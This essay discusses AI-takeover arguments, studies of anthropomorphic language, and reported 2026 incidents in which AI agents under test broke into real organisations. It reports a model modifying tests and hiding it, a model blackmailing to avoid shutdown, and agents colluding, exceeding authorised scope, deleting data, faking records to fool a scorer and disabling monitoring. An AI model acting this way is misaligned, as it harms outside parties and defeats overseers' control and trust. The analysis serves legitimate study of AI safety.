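After reading the book, Lance Fortnow wrote *Computers Don't Want*, which rejects all talk of AI desires. He starts from the Turing machine, an abstract model of a computer that follows simple instructions, reads and writes memory, and produces an output. He cites Rice's theorem, a proof that no general method can tell from any program's code whether its output will have a given interesting property. So we often can't work out what a program will do, but he warns against taking our ignorance as evidence that it has desires.

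He also says that in the third chapter Yudkowsky and Soares make the subtle argument that people can reason about an AI as though it had wants, but that in the chapters that follow they "go all in" and treat it as having preferences and acting in its own interest. He has no doubt that a crafty, sentient AI set on destroying humanity could do so. But he worries more about people who misuse AI or trust it too much, and thinks we can reduce those risks while continuing to develop the technology.

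Whether a computer only follows its instructions depends on what "instructions" means. A computer running a language model faithfully carries out instructions that are mostly multiplications and additions, but the model can still ignore the user's instructions. *Resources for Chapter 2*, also in the companion, adds that AI systems are code but differ from software that people write by hand. Soares says that when an AI tries to escape from a test, engineers can't find a line reading "escape lab equals true" and change it to false.

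Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a mild example. According to the system card quoted in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, the model sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers directly instead of writing a program to compute them, or by modifying the tests. Some users reported that it hid what it had done. Neither they nor Anthropic had asked for this, though the computer had followed every instruction in its code.

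Fortnow is right that an AI's goal-oriented behaviour is a property of its training, but a heat-seeking missile's tendency to follow an aircraft is likewise a property of its design, and the pilot still has to dodge it even though it doesn't want anything. One could drop the word "want" and say instead that the system takes actions that tend to bring about some result, and takes different ones when those fail. The forecast would be the same, whatever the system feels.

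The misplaced trust he worries about could also lead to the harm the book warns of. A system with bad goals could do little harm until somebody gave it passwords, money or control of a laboratory, and people who trusted it too much would give it those things.

Still, Fortnow's complaint about the shift between chapters has merit. We are justified in saying that a system acts "as though" it wants something only as far as its behaviour stays consistent. Fabre's wasp looked purposeful until he moved its cricket forty times and it repeated the same routine each time. To forecast a takeover, Yudkowsky and Soares need a system that pursues the same result in situations nobody has observed, beyond the task it was given, and strongly enough to oppose correction. Neither a definition of wanting nor the robustness of a route planner shows that an AI will behave this way.

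Some of their own evidence points the other way. Flattering users and inventing legal cases look more like the squirrel's urge to hide nuts than like a plan, and Soares himself describes such drives as shallow. A chatbot that can't stop flattering people isn't steering towards much. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that humans also have a jumble of inherited urges and make elaborate plans to satisfy them. More capable AI systems may well do the same, but that is a prediction about how training works at a larger scale. Researchers can test it by checking whether one goal explains what a system does across many settings, and whether it explains more as systems improve.

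### A reviewer who moved partway

Andrew Miller (2025), in *Book Review*, also thinks the book fails to establish that AI will develop preferences. He accepts much of the book, agreeing that computers have advantages over brains, that nobody properly understands current AI systems, and that people usually get complicated technology right by trial and error. But he counts five premises that must all be true for the conclusion to follow: AI will develop preferences, the preferences will conflict with ours, the AI will try to eliminate us, it will succeed, and we won't get to learn from our mistakes.

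Miller is right about the argument's structure, which counts heavily against the book's certainty. If each premise had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion would have a 59% chance. That is far from certain, but still high enough to worry about. Miller goes too far when he says that the policy loses its urgency if any premise is false, since nobody will know in advance whether one is.

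Miller's main objection concerns the map-reading car, a robotaxi in the book. He says it finds a way round a closed road, just as a chess program defends its queen, because its design produces those outputs from those inputs. He concludes that a system that doesn't "genuinely" want anything wouldn't care about being shut down. Yudkowsky and Soares would accept the comparison with chess, since Deep Blue wants to win in their sense, and the overnight scheduling program could block a switch-off without caring about anything. But Miller also asks why skill at solving problems must bring persistent goals that an AI would protect from modification. That is a fair question, and the chapter, which he puts at about 2,500 words, should have discussed it at greater length.

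Miller reposted the review in his newsletter, Changing Lanes, in 2026 and added evidence that had moved him. Anthropic had asked models to grade transcripts. The models judged the same transcripts positively about 74% of the time when told that a negative judgement would lead to the author's punishment, and 3% of the time when told that a positive judgement would. He concluded that these models act on the consequences they anticipate, which is "not yet a goal" but a gesture towards one.

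That seems a reasonable amount to change one's mind. The models let a consequence override their assigned job, which is more than following a route. Their choice was also rather kind, so unintended preferences need not be hostile. But the experiment is little evidence of whether a model would pursue the same end in the next task.

### What the parables are for

Miller also complained that the book spends about ten pages on whether an AI would want anything and four chapters on a science fiction story. Every chapter also opens with a parable. I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review* describes one about the Correct-Nest aliens, bird-like creatures who care deeply about how many stones are in their nests. This parable lets readers see how an intelligent creature could be devoted to something that seems pointless to everybody else. The reviewer thinks the parables introduce the arguments, give them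 emotional appeal, and probably account for the book's popularity.

The book's long story follows Sable, an AI that causes human extinction. In *Resources for Part II*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the story isn't a prediction, and that stories can be "compelling in ways that dry reason cannot". They warn readers against getting attached to one version, because every added detail makes a story less likely. A plot with ten turning points, each 80% likely, has about an 11% chance of happening as written. They claim that many different plots end the same way, much as a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing how. The companion page *Why did you pick this setup?* invites anyone who finds the story unpersuasive to write an equally detailed one. It warns that optimistic versions tend to make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless, and adds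 that the case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book.

So the allegorical reading doesn't fit Sable. Čapek used artificial workers to write about labour, but Sable stands for a future AI, and the book also makes the story's claim about such an AI in plain prose.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book offers "vague theoretical arguments, illustrated through lengthy parables and analogies" where readers would expect evidence. They have a stake in the matter, since they write that their own critics say their work will destroy the world, but the complaint is partly right. The Correct-Nest aliens can show that an intelligent creature could have strange goals, but not that gradient descent tends to produce such goals. The support for that claim comes from the ambiguous training data and the cheating programs.

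In the discussion of *Too many metaphors*, another LessWrong post, one participant offered a good general rule, that analogies work best when they support a precise concept and badly when they replace one. Another replied that ideas such as optimisation had been completely new and hard to grasp, and that metaphors had helped a great deal. A teacher can respect both views by stating the concept right after the metaphor.

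The video channel AI in Context retold the Sable story for a general audience in a 40-minute film that also covered the book's main arguments. According to the channel's notes, *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the filmmakers cut several plot points for simplicity and made Sable more like existing AI systems. In the book, Sable reasons in raw numbers instead of words, which the most powerful models didn't do at the time of the changes. Making Sable more like existing systems gave sceptical viewers one less reason to dismiss the story as fantasy.

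### The Harvard audience

On 11 March 2026, Soares presented the book's case to about 180 people at Harvard. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

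They could match the answers of 89 people. The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded. The average answer rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, because people chose among seven bands and the median moved from the 40–60% band to the next one up. Fifty-four of the 89 stayed in the same band, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

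The people who knew least about the subject moved most:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

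One more person had heard nothing about the arguments before. The groups were very small. The 60% of newcomers who moved up were nine people, and the 20% of experts who moved down were two, which could easily be chance. None of the ten experts moved up, which is more telling, though they had probably heard the arguments already. People also rated their earlier familiarity only after the event, when an hour of discussion might have changed how much they thought they had known.

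In this self-selected audience, 93% already agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of voters in a 2023 national poll. The survey therefore doesn't show how a less interested audience would react.

Random changes of mind would have lowered about as many estimates as they raised, so something about the evening probably raised the estimates. Without a control group, though, nobody can separate the effect of the arguments from that of Soares's manner or a wish to please the organisers. Kestin and Soares point out that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, and take this as a sign of real changes in belief, but a skilful speaker with a bad argument could have the same effect. People answered straight after the event, so the survey can't show whether anybody still held the new view a month later.

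### Do vivid stories change what people support?

Two studies from 2026 had the control groups that the Harvard survey lacked, though neither was about AI takeover. For *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American parents to read about the climate in 2050. Some read a factual report, while others read a letter that an AI system had written in the voice of a person living then, or of their own child. Each version described one future with strong climate policies and one without.

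Both kinds of letter increased empathy for future generations. Neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policies, and neither made parents significantly more likely to donate a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. A letter from one's own child worked no better than a letter from a stranger. The letters also made the good future seem less likely.

Powdthavee and colleagues analysed only the 1,654 parents who had read about both futures, which excluded almost a third of otherwise eligible participants. More people met this condition in the report group than in either letter group, so the groups may have differed in ways that random assignment would normally prevent. But the exclusions are unlikely to explain the whole result, because parents who finished two letters should, if anything, have been the most receptive.

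In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people use an AI system that suggested details to write a story about their own lives. One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to science funding, and the story began with a specialist appointment 14 months away. The other, with 894, was about a cyberattack on satellites. The researchers compared these writers with people who read an expert's story on the same issue and with people who used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

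Writing made both risks feel closer than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 to 0.38 standard deviations. It also raised support for satellite security, by 0.54 standard deviations compared with reading the expert's story and by 0.67 compared with writing about something unrelated. For science funding, the increases were 0.16 and 0.10, and the smaller one was not statistically significant. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a weaker effect on science funding because it divides people more. The two experiments also used different questions, which may explain part of the gap.

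In both experiments, as at Harvard, the estimated effects were larger among people who knew less about the issue. This makes it more believable that newcomers are easier to persuade, and suggests that a warning about takeover may have most of its effect on people hearing it for the first time, who are also the least able to spot a bad argument.

The Sable story differs from both sets of materials. The satellite stories described a disruption to the writer's own day, with better security as an obvious remedy. The Sable story ends in extinction and takes place mostly among machines and companies. If it affects readers as the climate letters did, they may come away moved but less hopeful. Readers who think the good ending is out of reach have less reason to support the international halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want. None of these studies separated the effect of saying that an AI "wants" something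 from the effect of the rest of the message. Researchers at New York University set out to do that in a controlled test of wording.

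## The New York University experiment: does describing AI as a mind change opinions?

Critics of anthropomorphic language think that people who read that a system "understands" or "decides" will overestimate it and lose sight of whoever built it. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) write that such language oversells the system, promotes misplaced trust, and puts the machine "in the driver's seat", which obscures the people who build and use it. They would rather we talked about what a model is "good for" than what it is "good at".

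The complaint about overselling dates back to 1976, when the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned, in a passage Bender and Inie quote, that a researcher who names the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" may mislead a lot of people, including himself. He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood something. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* makes the complaint about responsibility, arguing that responsibility looks more ambiguous when we say a system "decided" than when we say a company configured, tested and deployed it.

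McDermott's advice is good for researchers whatever the public thinks. But the claims about trust and blame are predictions about readers, and people often repeat them without evidence. For example, *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) cites an experiment by Inie, Bender and two colleagues to support the view that seeing AI as human-like inflates trust and expectations, but that experiment found no overall effect on trust.

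### Two wordings and a set of warnings

Four researchers, three of them at New York University, tested the predictions more broadly in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026). Between January and May 2026 they recruited 900 people in the United States through Prolific, excluding anyone with a computer science degree or a course on AI. Participants answered questions about AI, read three articles totaling seven or eight pages, and then answered more questions. They also took a three-question reading test after each article, and the researchers dropped anyone who got fewer than seven of the nine answers right, which left 815 people.

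Two groups read about language models, one in human-like wording (175 people) and one in plain wording (162). Two other groups read about recommender systems, also in human-like wording (191) or plain wording (190). To make the plain versions, the researchers replaced verbs associated with human activity, so that a model "processes" a problem instead of thinking about it. They also described the system as a tool rather than an actor. Recommenders are "smart engines" that make predictions in the human-like version and algorithms "that companies use to make predictions" in the plain one.

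The fifth group, of 97 people, read warnings of severe danger in excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a newspaper story about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of a test in which its model blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being shut down. The experiment included this group to check whether one reading session could change opinions at all.

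The questions covered five subjects:

- Responsibility for harm. In short scenarios, such as a restaurant chatbot giving the wrong opening hours, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most to least responsible.
- Loss of control. They agreed or disagreed with statements such as that people may be unable to turn off sufficiently advanced AI.
- Replacement of workers. They judged whether AI would match doctors and teachers within 10–20 years, whether they would prefer it, and whether it would replace experts or human company.
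- Safety testing. They rated how far testing can prevent various problems.
- Society. They rated AI's overall effect from mostly positive to mostly negative.

Before and after reading, participants also described a picture of someone using a chatbot. A language model counted the phrases that described the chatbot in human terms, and the researchers checked a sample of its counts by hand.

### What a Bayes factor says about a null result

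Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors because they can provide evidence either that wording makes a difference or that it makes none. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. A high P value can't show that wording makes no difference, because it could also result from too small a sample.

The researchers compared the hypothesis that wording has no effect with the hypothesis that it has some effect, in either direction, with a size drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. For questions on a five-point scale, the curve had a standard deviation of half a point. They treated a Bayes factor above 3 as moderate evidence for the favoured hypothesis, above 10 as strong evidence, and between one third and 3 as inconclusive.

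For the question about society, the factor was 8.2 in favour of no effect. This number multiplies the odds of no effect that one held beforehand, so the final odds are 8.2 to 1 only for someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely. That person should now put the chance of no effect at 89%. A critic who had been 80% sure of an effect should now be about 33% sure of one.

The factor also depends on how large an effect the critic expected. Among readers of the language model texts, the factor for the question about society was 6.6. If the researchers had expected effects half as large, it would have been 3.4, which is barely moderate evidence. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against critics who expect large changes of opinion than against those who expect small ones.

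### What wording changed, and what the warnings changed

When the researchers combined the two technologies, 12 of their 13 measures favoured no effect of wording, with factors between 3.8 and 9.2. The exception, whether AI will be as good as human teachers, was inconclusive. In the table of main results, the wording columns give the change among readers of the human-like text minus the change among readers of the plain one, calculated from rounded averages. In the two responsibility rows, a higher number means less responsible, because 1 was the top rank.

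| Measure | Scale | Wording effect, language models | Wording effect, recommenders | Combined Bayes factor for no effect | Change after reading warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's responsibility | rank 1–3 | −0.01 | +0.04 | 6.4 | +0.05 |
| AI system's responsibility | rank 1–3 | −0.06 | +0.04 | 7.3 | −0.07 |
| Loss of control | 5 points | +0.12 | −0.06 | 7.1 | −0.14 |
| Replacement of workers | 0–1 | +0.03 | −0.01 | 9.2 | 0.00 |
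| Confidence in safety testing | 5 points | −0.09 | +0.03 | 8.0 | −0.32 |
| Benefit to society | 5 points | 0.00 | +0.05 | 8.2 | −0.40 |

The wording effects are tiny, and most point in opposite directions for the two technologies. A rough calculation from the paper's P values suggests that wording is unlikely to have changed the average answer about society by more than about 0.15 points, while the warnings lowered it by 0.40.

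The evidence is weaker for each technology separately. It favoured no effect on seven measures for language models and ten for recommenders, and the rest were inconclusive. Loss of control, the measure most relevant to takeover warnings, was inconclusive for language models. People who read the human-like text were slightly more worried than those who read the plain one, as the critics would predict, but a difference of 0.12 could easily be due to chance.

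The warnings clearly made readers less confident that testing can make AI safe and less positive about AI in general. The Bayes factor for a change was about 37 for safety testing and over 147,000 for society. Readers didn't change their minds about how far users or developers are to blame, or about replacing workers.

Agreement with the statements about loss of control fell after people read the warnings, but the researchers asked about different statements before and after. One of the earlier statements was that AI can influence people's opinions, which is easier to agree with than the claim that nobody will be able to turn it off. Agreement also fell in the other four groups, by 0.29 to 0.75 points, so the warnings may well have raised concern despite this drop. The researchers' analysis couldn't detect such an effect because it compared the warned group only with its own earlier answers.

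Hou and colleagues also report that people who had read the warnings used more human-like phrases when describing a chatbot. They call the evidence strong, but the factor they print is 2.7, which is inconclusive by their own thresholds. If the figure is right, this is only a hint that reading frightening articles leads people to talk about AI as a mind. Human-like wording in the neutral texts didn't have this effect for language models, where the factor for no difference was 18. For recommenders, the result was inconclusive.

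### What the texts left out

All four neutral texts were explainers, adapted from sources such as MIT Technology Review and the chipmaker Nvidia. They barely mentioned machines seeking power. The closest passage describes an OpenAI team that was working out how to stop a hypothetical superintelligence "from going rogue". In the plain version, the team studies how to get "predictable and reliable outcomes" from very advanced models. That edit removes the danger along with the human-like wording, yet the two groups' answers hardly differed.

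The warnings, by contrast, are full of desire language: AIs pursue goals, seek power and deceive their supervisors. The researchers didn't write a plain version of them, so nobody knows how much of the 0.40-point drop came from this language and how much from the blackmail described. Hou and colleagues suggest that substance may matter more than style. That's plausible, but they showed it only for texts that contained little to fear.

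Even the plain texts contained "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "neural network". Bender and Inie also object to "artificial intelligence", so by their standard the experiment compared strongly anthropomorphic language with a weaker form of it. Participants had also been exposed to such language for years, and 89% had used a chatbot. Half an hour of reading careful prose may not undo the effects of that exposure. Like Hoes and Gilardi's Zurich experiments with headlines, this one tested a single exposure, and its researchers say that repeated exposure might have more effect.

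### Earlier experiments on trust and blame

The results on trust mostly agree with Hou's. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 954 people chose which of two invented products, such as two shopping assistants, they would trust more. One was described in human-like terms and the other plainly. When people thought about using the products themselves, they chose the human-like description 51% of the time, which is close enough to half to be chance. They did prefer human-like descriptions of recommenders and personal assistants. Bender was one of the researchers, and she deserves credit for helping to publish a result that didn't support her side. But the 2026 essay still asserts that such language promotes misplaced trust.

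Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, did find an effect on beliefs. They showed 470 people either no video or a short one presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. The three videos correspond to Dennett's physical, design and intentional stances. People who saw the companion video rated language models higher on mental capacities, such as having intentions, averaging 2.76 on a seven-point scale compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The effect held up in a second study with 604 people.

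However, the companion video described language models as possible friends, which is a claim about them and not just a choice of verbs. It also didn't produce the misplaced trust that critics fear, since people trusted the models' answers less after the companion video (4.31) than after the tool video (4.77). The machine video may have helped, since people who saw it relied less on answers that contradicted themselves.

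Experiments on blame are harder to reconcile with Hou's. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) studied a case like the 2018 Christie's sale of a portrait for $432,500, which was publicized as the work of an AI. People who read about the AI as an artist gave it more responsibility than people who read about it as a tool. They also gave less to the human artist and more to the technologist who had developed the algorithm. Responsibility therefore shifted away from the person using the system, whereas critics mostly worry that its makers will escape it.

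Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, came closer to the critics' worry. They had 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a program whose recommended cure for a cold put several people in hospital. In one version the program "made an error", while in the other it merely generated the recommendation. In the study's statistical model, readers of the first version held the company less responsible, and those with little experience of AI held the program more responsible. But the simple averages hardly differ between versions, and the company's average responsibility was slightly higher in the error version (72 out of 100) than in the other (69), the opposite of the model's result. The study therefore gives only weak support to their conclusion that such wording is dangerous.

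A difference in design might explain why these experiments conflict with Hou's. Petersen and Almor changed the description of the accident and then asked who was to blame. Hou's participants read a general article and then judged unrelated scenarios that were worded the same for everyone. The wording of a sentence could affect how readers assign blame for the event it describes without changing their views on AI in general. Petersen and Almor describe an older example that doesn't involve computers, in which readers blamed a woman more for a fire when "she toppled the candle" than when "the candle toppled".

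If wording does move blame onto AI, users or victims may end up bearing it. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 Americans acted as jurors in cases where AI had done harm, and 36% of them put some of the fault on the AI itself. The researchers then explained that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the blame again. The blame often moved to the user or the victim, in 27% to 73% of cases depending on how one counts. Under the strictest American rule, a victim who is even slightly at fault gets no compensation. The researchers didn't vary the wording, so the study doesn't show whether the phrase "the AI decided" makes the problem worse.

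### One warning, written three ways

Suppose a writer wants to warn people about a video app whose recommender shows them a lot of angry videos. The writer could put it in desire language, describe the mechanism, or make the company the subject:

- Desire language: "The app wants to keep you watching. It has learned that anger holds your attention, and if you mute one angry channel it will find you another."
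- Mechanism: "The app's software estimates how long you will watch each video and puts the highest estimate at the top. People often watch angry videos for longer, so these tend to come first. If you mute one angry channel, the next video may well come from another."
- Company: "The company ranks videos by viewing time because it sells more advertising when people watch for longer. This puts angry videos near the top. The company could rank videos by what users say they value, and it has chosen not to."

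The desire version is the shortest and predicts well what happens when a user mutes a channel. But like Chapman's phrase about recommenders recruiting people, it could mislead readers into thinking the software seeks anger for its own sake and would resist being changed.

The mechanism version avoids these mistakes, and readers can work out from it that a different score would produce a different feed. But it is no clearer about who is responsible than the desire version, because it doesn't mention anyone choosing anything. Removing the mental verbs therefore addresses the complaint about overselling but not the one about accountability. Plain wording may also be harder to follow. In the experiment, Hou excluded 38 of the 200 people given the plain text on language models and 25 of the 200 given the human-like one. The recommender texts showed no such gap, so the difference may be due to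 chance.

Describing the mechanism works well here because ranking is one simple calculation. It works less well for a system that passes Bennett's test by finding new ways to reach its goal, because a writer can't list the steps in advance.

Readers of the company version learn whom to complain to, but they learn less about why angry videos rise. Its last sentence also makes a claim about what people were thinking, which needs separate evidence. The managers may never have considered another ranking, so without a document or a witness, the writer should claim only what they "could" have done.

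Hou's experiment suggests that swapping the desire version for the mechanism version would do little to change how good or dangerous people think AI is in general, at least straight after reading. It doesn't show what the company version would add, because the plain recommender text mixed sentences about mechanisms and companies, and none of the questions about blame involved a recommender. Petersen and Almor's story of Dr. A.I. comes closer to testing the company version, but even its plain wording described how the program worked more than what the company had decided. Nobody has yet given people the same warning in all three wordings and asked who should fix the problem.

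## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents and how they were described

In most experiments on wording, participants read general articles or invented cases. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents being tested had broken into the computers of real organisations. Investigators, reporters and lawyers described the break-ins in very different words.

The break-ins also blurred a distinction that people had relied on since 2023, between the harms of existing software, such as bias, and talk of takeover, which Bender could say directed attention to "imaginary scenarios". Now AI systems had got into strangers' private data without anyone asking them to. That damage was real, but it doesn't fit neatly under present harms if these come only from systems already in use, because most of the OpenAI agents ran on a research model that the company didn't intend to release.

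### What the agents did

During a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. Each agent in the test has to break into a practice program through one particular flaw and bring back a hidden code as proof. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

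OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in the days after 7 July and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined the attack on Hugging Face, which peaked on 11 July. They got into private database records and files and shared what they found. A large fraction of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

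The agents could have passed their test without any of this, because within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct code for any task. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed that an automatic scorer would also read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had obtained the code improperly. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check.

On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. It later found a fourth incident, from January. Each time, the instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had set up the test wrongly and left it connected. Anthropic describes the four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September:

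- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model went on to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded users' data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model got into accounts that had nothing to do with the test, and stopped when it realised they were real.
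- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

### Explaining the agents' conduct

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI first reported that its agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues came to a different conclusion. They had an AI model sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 in shared equipment or passwords. An agent could have several reasons, but the main one was learning about the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30.

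The difference matters for preventing a repeat. If the agents had mainly wanted answers, OpenAI could have protected itself by guarding the answers better. Since they could already produce the answers, telling them how the scoring really worked might have helped more. Dennett's intentional stance is useful here because a goal of passing and a false belief about the scorer together explain why hundreds of agents attacked a company that wasn't running their test.

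This explanation also predicts that cheating is likely to be more common in tests with many impossible tasks, because an agent can pass those only by cheating. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs can't be broken into through the intended flaw, though its designers hadn't planned it that way.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks in experiments that could only help other agents, so a goal of passing one's own test doesn't explain everything they did. One agent considering this reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that thinks it is already disqualified has little to lose, but that doesn't explain why it would help the others. One researcher pointed out to the investigators that agents had been trained to cooperate in certain cases, which may be why.

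Many agents recorded that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote that the user had authorised only the practice server, and another concluded, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical worries occasionally changed what agents did. One agent refused to take part and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to private data, but none of the agents tried to alert a human.

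Anthropic first described its own incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that the systems it attacked were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew that account and called the conduct misaligned. It now blames "biased reasoning", meaning that the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way justified continuing. It also blames "recklessness", because they kept working on the task even when this could do harm.

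The evidence for this is fairly good. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript, with edits that made it clearer that the internet was real. The model admitted more often that it might do real harm, but carried on much as before unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed fresh copies of the model individual results from the incident, without the rest of the transcript. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the task. The belief that everything was simulated therefore looks more like an excuse for the model's behaviour than the cause of it.

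Opus 4.7 behaved differently. It identified its target as a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise, and it attacked much less often when Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. Clear rules about permission would therefore probably have helped with Opus 4.7, but Mythos 5 might have found reasons to dismiss them.

Anthropic also built a simulated test that could be solved only by going outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. These figures may not apply to real systems, because the newer models took such actions only after correctly writing that they were in a simulation.

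There is reason to be cautious about Anthropic's accounts, because the company was judging its own product two months before it sold shares to the public. But its second account was harsher than its first, and the company has agreed to let METR investigate. It also admitted that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

The same warning applies to METR's account of motives, which relies heavily on what the agents wrote as they reasoned. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. Their main conclusion is safer than the exact percentages because the agents' actions support it, since hundreds of them worked for days on ways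 to fool a scorer.

The two companies' incidents differ on concealment. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to hide what it had done. At least 96 of the OpenAI transcripts contained entries the agents had faked, though all the fakes the investigators noticed were small, obvious tests. According to their written reasoning, the agents meant to fool the automatic scorer, and the investigators found only rare and fairly weak signs of a wish to deceive people. But a faked record would mislead a person who read it, even if it was meant for the scorer.

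### Whom the descriptions hold responsible

Wijk and colleagues explain the agents' conduct in detail but don't say who was to blame. Their agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions and left out both the company's safeguards and how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI also chose which dates they could examine and had the right to remove confidential information. Several readers complained about these terms in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, and one said the report couldn't be called independent at all. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. Even so, the report discusses the agents' motives at length without explaining what the company should have done.

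Anthropic partly identifies who was responsible. It says its models fell short, its testing before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and a partner had built the faulty tests. We normally use "reckless" for people, and readers could take it to mean that Claude is the one at fault. But most of the assessment is about what Anthropic should change in its training and testing.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he calls the company a public nuisance and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes the state's view that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading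 and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes Bonta as saying, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." His objection is almost the same as Doctorow's complaint about accountability sinks.

The suit explains how agents on a test could reach an outside company and keep attacking it for days, but not why they would want to. It also predicts that such incidents will become more frequent and more serious without better safeguards. Bonta said this was one of 80 known incidents.

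Bonta's complaint also uses a lot of desire language, describing models that "cheat on tasks" and "attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". This language helps the case against the company, though critics of anthropomorphic language might expect the opposite. An attack is foreseeable only if someone could have known what the agents tended to do. Similarly, a dog owner who knew the animal was inclined to bite has a weaker excuse when it bites someone, and the owner remains responsible.

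The word "deceive" can still mislead readers, because the investigators did not find that the July agents lied to their human supervisors. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often reasoned about getting past automatic security checks, which supports the complaint if "monitors" means software. Boone reports that the complaint also relies on OpenAI's later disclosure that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

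OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major companies. Those incidents weaken Bonta's suggestion that OpenAI's culture alone was the cause, but they also make it harder for OpenAI to say that nobody could have seen the attack coming.

The lawsuits show that the division between present harms and takeover talk matters little to a court. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, alleging that it hurts children and gives dangerous medical advice. Those states, like California in its suit over the break-in, accuse the company of causing harm with a product it should have made safer.

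### "Rogue" agents in the news

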